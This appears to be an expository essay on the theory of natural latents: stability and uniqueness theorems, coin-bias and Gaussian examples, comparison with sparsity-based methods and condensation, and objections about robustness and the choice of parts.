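*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof. If we know Λ and then see X₁, at most ε₂ of uncertainty about Λ′ remains. Seeing X₁ removes as much uncertainty as the information X₁ and Λ′ share given Λ. This is at most the information X₁ shares with X₂ and Λ′ together, given Λ. X₂ contributes at most ε₁ of that, and Λ′ adds at most ε₂ because X₂ already nearly determines it. The total uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is therefore at most ε₁ + 2ε₂.

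Wentworth and Lorell apply this to the coin, treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the majority in the first batch. The mediation error is zero. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is therefore at most 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own majority, we need to count the redundancy error only once, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins that are almost fair.

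### Two people who predict equally well

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between the two variables. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses.

Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of every latent Bob might use only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each is a mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

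For example, Alice might describe two separated chunks of gas at equilibrium by their common pressure and temperature. Given these, the detailed states of the chunks are almost independent, and we can estimate both quantities accurately from either chunk. Bob might track every molecule in the gas between the chunks. Alice's latent is approximately a function of Bob's, although Bob's contains far more information. The theorem guarantees that this function exists, but not that Bob can compute it easily or that Alice can find it.

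### How close the coin comes

In the coin example, the majority and the bias each meet one condition well, but neither meets both exactly. To compare them, we can use the measure of redundancy error in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), which is how much more the missing part would tell us about the latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and all the figures below are in bits:

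| Latent | Information about both batches | Dependence left unexplained | Lost without batch 1 | Lost without batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 4.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority in batch 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Number of heads in batch 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total number of heads | 11.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The same post proves that, for any latent and any two parts, the two losses add up to the information in the latent, plus the dependence the latent leaves unexplained, minus the information the parts share. For the exact bias, the sum is 4.9 + 0 − 3.9 = 1.0.

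More flips would not reduce the loss of half a bit. The second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of our estimate of the bias, and halving the variance gives us half a bit of information about the bias however much data we already had. But the information that the batches share grows with the number of flips, so the loss becomes smaller relative to it.

The total number of heads does not work as well as the bias, even though dividing it by 2,000 gives an excellent estimate of the bias. Anyone who knows the total and sees one batch can work out exactly how many heads are in the other, so knowing the total makes the batches more dependent than before. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives a version of this example with die rolls and warns that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve such fine details.

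Some data have no useful natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of two flips of a coin of unknown bias, which are too few to reveal the bias. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of one part of the data always equals some function of the other part, and the two parts are independent given that shared value.

Even a little noise destroys this property. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of two copies of a random bit. If we replace one copy with an independent random bit 1 per cent of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is now possible, so there is no varying quantity that each copy alone determines with certainty.

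Gaussian observations have the same problem. If two of them have a correlation below 1, any latent that can be computed exactly from either one alone must be constant. If the latent must instead be a perfect mediator, the larger of its two redundancy errors is at least ½log₂(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation. This bound approaches half a bit as the observations become more alike. If we allow both mediation and redundancy errors and minimize the largest, it is still about 0.21 bits for nearly identical observations and falls to zero only when they are exactly the same.

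### Information without coordinates

The uniqueness theorem fixes the information in a natural latent but not its coordinates. If pressure and temperature together form a natural latent, any invertible function of the pair is an equally good one. Rotating the two by 45 degrees, which counts as a failure in structural methods, is one such function.

Structural methods can return separate coordinates only if the true process satisfies their assumptions. They also rely on different evidence from strong redundancy. Methods based on sparse links separate latents that affect different observations, while strong redundancy requires the whole natural latent to be recoverable from every observed part.

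These requirements can conflict. Suppose a table of film ratings includes only one silent film, and its rating is an anchor feature for the latent taste for silent films. This taste affects no other rating and is independent of other tastes. If the ratings contain no noise and the other latents also meet the conditions, the taste is identifiable under the 2022 theorem on sparse links. But if we remove the film, we can't infer the taste from the remaining ratings, so redundancy fails. Mediation doesn't require this latent, because the taste explains no dependence between ratings.

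Adding a second silent film whose ratings depend only on the same taste would remove the conflict with the weak version of redundancy, because we could drop either film and still infer the taste from the other. If every latent had two such anchors, and the latents explained all the dependence between ratings, the latents would together form a natural latent in the weak sense. The uniqueness theorem would then determine them as a group, and the pattern of links could distinguish the individual latents.

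Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also combines the two ideas. According to *A Summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, the theory allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations. The taste for silent films could then have its own latent, tied to one rating. In a perfect condensation, we can compute each latent from any single observation it contributes to. A concept consists of a latent together with every other latent that contributes to all the same observations and at least one more. Two people with perfect condensations of the same data then agree on every concept.

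A natural latent is the special case in which a single latent contributes to every observation and contains everything the observations share. Condensation still doesn't provide all the coordinates, because it combines latents that contribute to exactly the same observations. Structural sparsity cannot separate these latents either.

Natural latents depend on the choice of parts much as structural sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. We can re-encode each part separately in any invertible way without affecting the natural latent, but combining parts can destroy it. For example, suppose two sensors always show the same random bit. We could record the first reading and whether the second agrees with it without losing any information. But the second entry would never vary, so the two entries would share no information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that people can agree on a division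 into parts. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* comments that their posts don't make clear how to find such a division in a general stream of data.

### A person's concept inside a finer model

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a practical reason for comparing models at different levels of detail. People's values concern high-level concepts, while an AI system might model the world in much finer detail. To act on those values, the system would have to find those concepts in its own model.

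Natural latents can help show that a person's concept is a function of a system's latents, even if it matches none of them individually. This holds if the person and the system make the same predictions about two parts of the world, the system's latents explain all the dependence between those parts, and the concept can be determined from either part alone. For example, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent across individual dogs, separate from the details of any one dog.

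A structural method works only if the person's concept is one of the latents it recovers. If the concept summarises many finer latents, the method's assumptions must hold for the summary, and sparsity among the finer latents doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a disease spreads through a city of 1,000 people, and each person can infect ten others chosen at random. The temporal graph of individuals contains only about 1 per cent of the possible links. Now suppose a health officer tracks the number of infections in each of ten districts with 100 residents. The 10,000 links between people give about 100 for each of the 100 ordered pairs of districts (counting a district paired with itself), so almost certainly every district affects every other. The coarse graph then has all 100 possible links and can't be used to separate the districts. If people infected only others in their own district, the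 coarse graph would have ten links, although the fine graph would contain the same share of links as before.

Links to observations can become denser in the same way. In data on many towns of 1,000 households each, two kinds of spending might depend only on a household's own wealth, so that each household's wealth has two anchor features. But a person describing a town may think in terms of average wealth and inequality. Both depend on every household, so both are linked to all 2,000 of the town's observations, and the pattern of links can't separate them.

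The town's average wealth and inequality can still form a natural latent. Suppose the households' wealth follows a distribution that depends only on these two quantities, and we divide the households at random into two groups of 500. Given the average and inequality, the groups are independent, and each group is large enough to estimate both quantities fairly accurately. For the same data, the sparse-links criterion therefore favours the individual households, while the natural-latent criterion favours the summary of the town. Neither criterion establishes that average and inequality are the right two coordinates for that summary.

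### Objections and replies

Two models may contain the same information but store it differently. The reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that a system with plenty of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete list of kinds of trees. The theorems would still apply, because "tree" is a function of the list, but someone searching the system for a single variable that means "tree" wouldn't find one. The reviewer considers this less of a problem for communication than for interpreting a model by hand.

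*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a more serious difficulty. Suppose Alice is almost certain that a cable transmits a million random bits perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice has a nearly perfect natural latent, the million-bit message. Bob's natural latent is empty because he expects almost no relationship between input and output for a latent to explain. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either person's beliefs into the other's, yet their latents differ by a million bits. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the assumption that both people make the same predictions.

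One commenter replied that this may be how concepts should behave, since a short scientific paper can completely change how researchers model the brain. They also suggested that a realistic person in Alice's position would keep a separate set of latents for each hypothesis about the cable. Both replies are reasonable for the cable, but neither restores the guarantee for a person and a system that predicts somewhat better than the person does.

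Wentworth and Lorell proposed a partial fix, which is to construct the latent by redrawing each part at random from its distribution given the other parts. For the cable, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies, though they still disagree about which values are likely. A similar bound holds for other distributions, but it grows with the number of parts.

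Another problem is that the earlier theory allowed latents that are partly random, so a natural latent could contain irrelevant noise. For example, the bias of a coin together with the future rainfall in Honolulu would count as a natural latent. The 2025 paper avoids this by requiring each part to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell initially thought that this lost no generality, because they had a proof that an approximate natural latent with randomness always implies one without it. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and an update to their post of the paper describes the problem as still open. The 2026 post *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* claims to settle it for Gaussian observations.

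Some concepts may also leave too few traces to be redundant. A reader commenting on the same post of the paper pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal. The sincerity of an apology might be an example. If two recordings of the apology don't determine whether it was sincere, sincerity isn't a natural latent of those recordings, even if the concept is clear to the people involved.

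A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that the approach is circular because it starts with familiar concepts, such as dogs, and works backwards to a definition that fits them. The reader contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with puzzling observations about heat and later arrived at entropy. The uniqueness theorem isn't circular, since it holds whatever concepts people have. The objection is stronger against the choice of parts. If we divide the world into individual dogs and then find that their general properties form a natural latent, we have already used the concept of a dog to group the observations.
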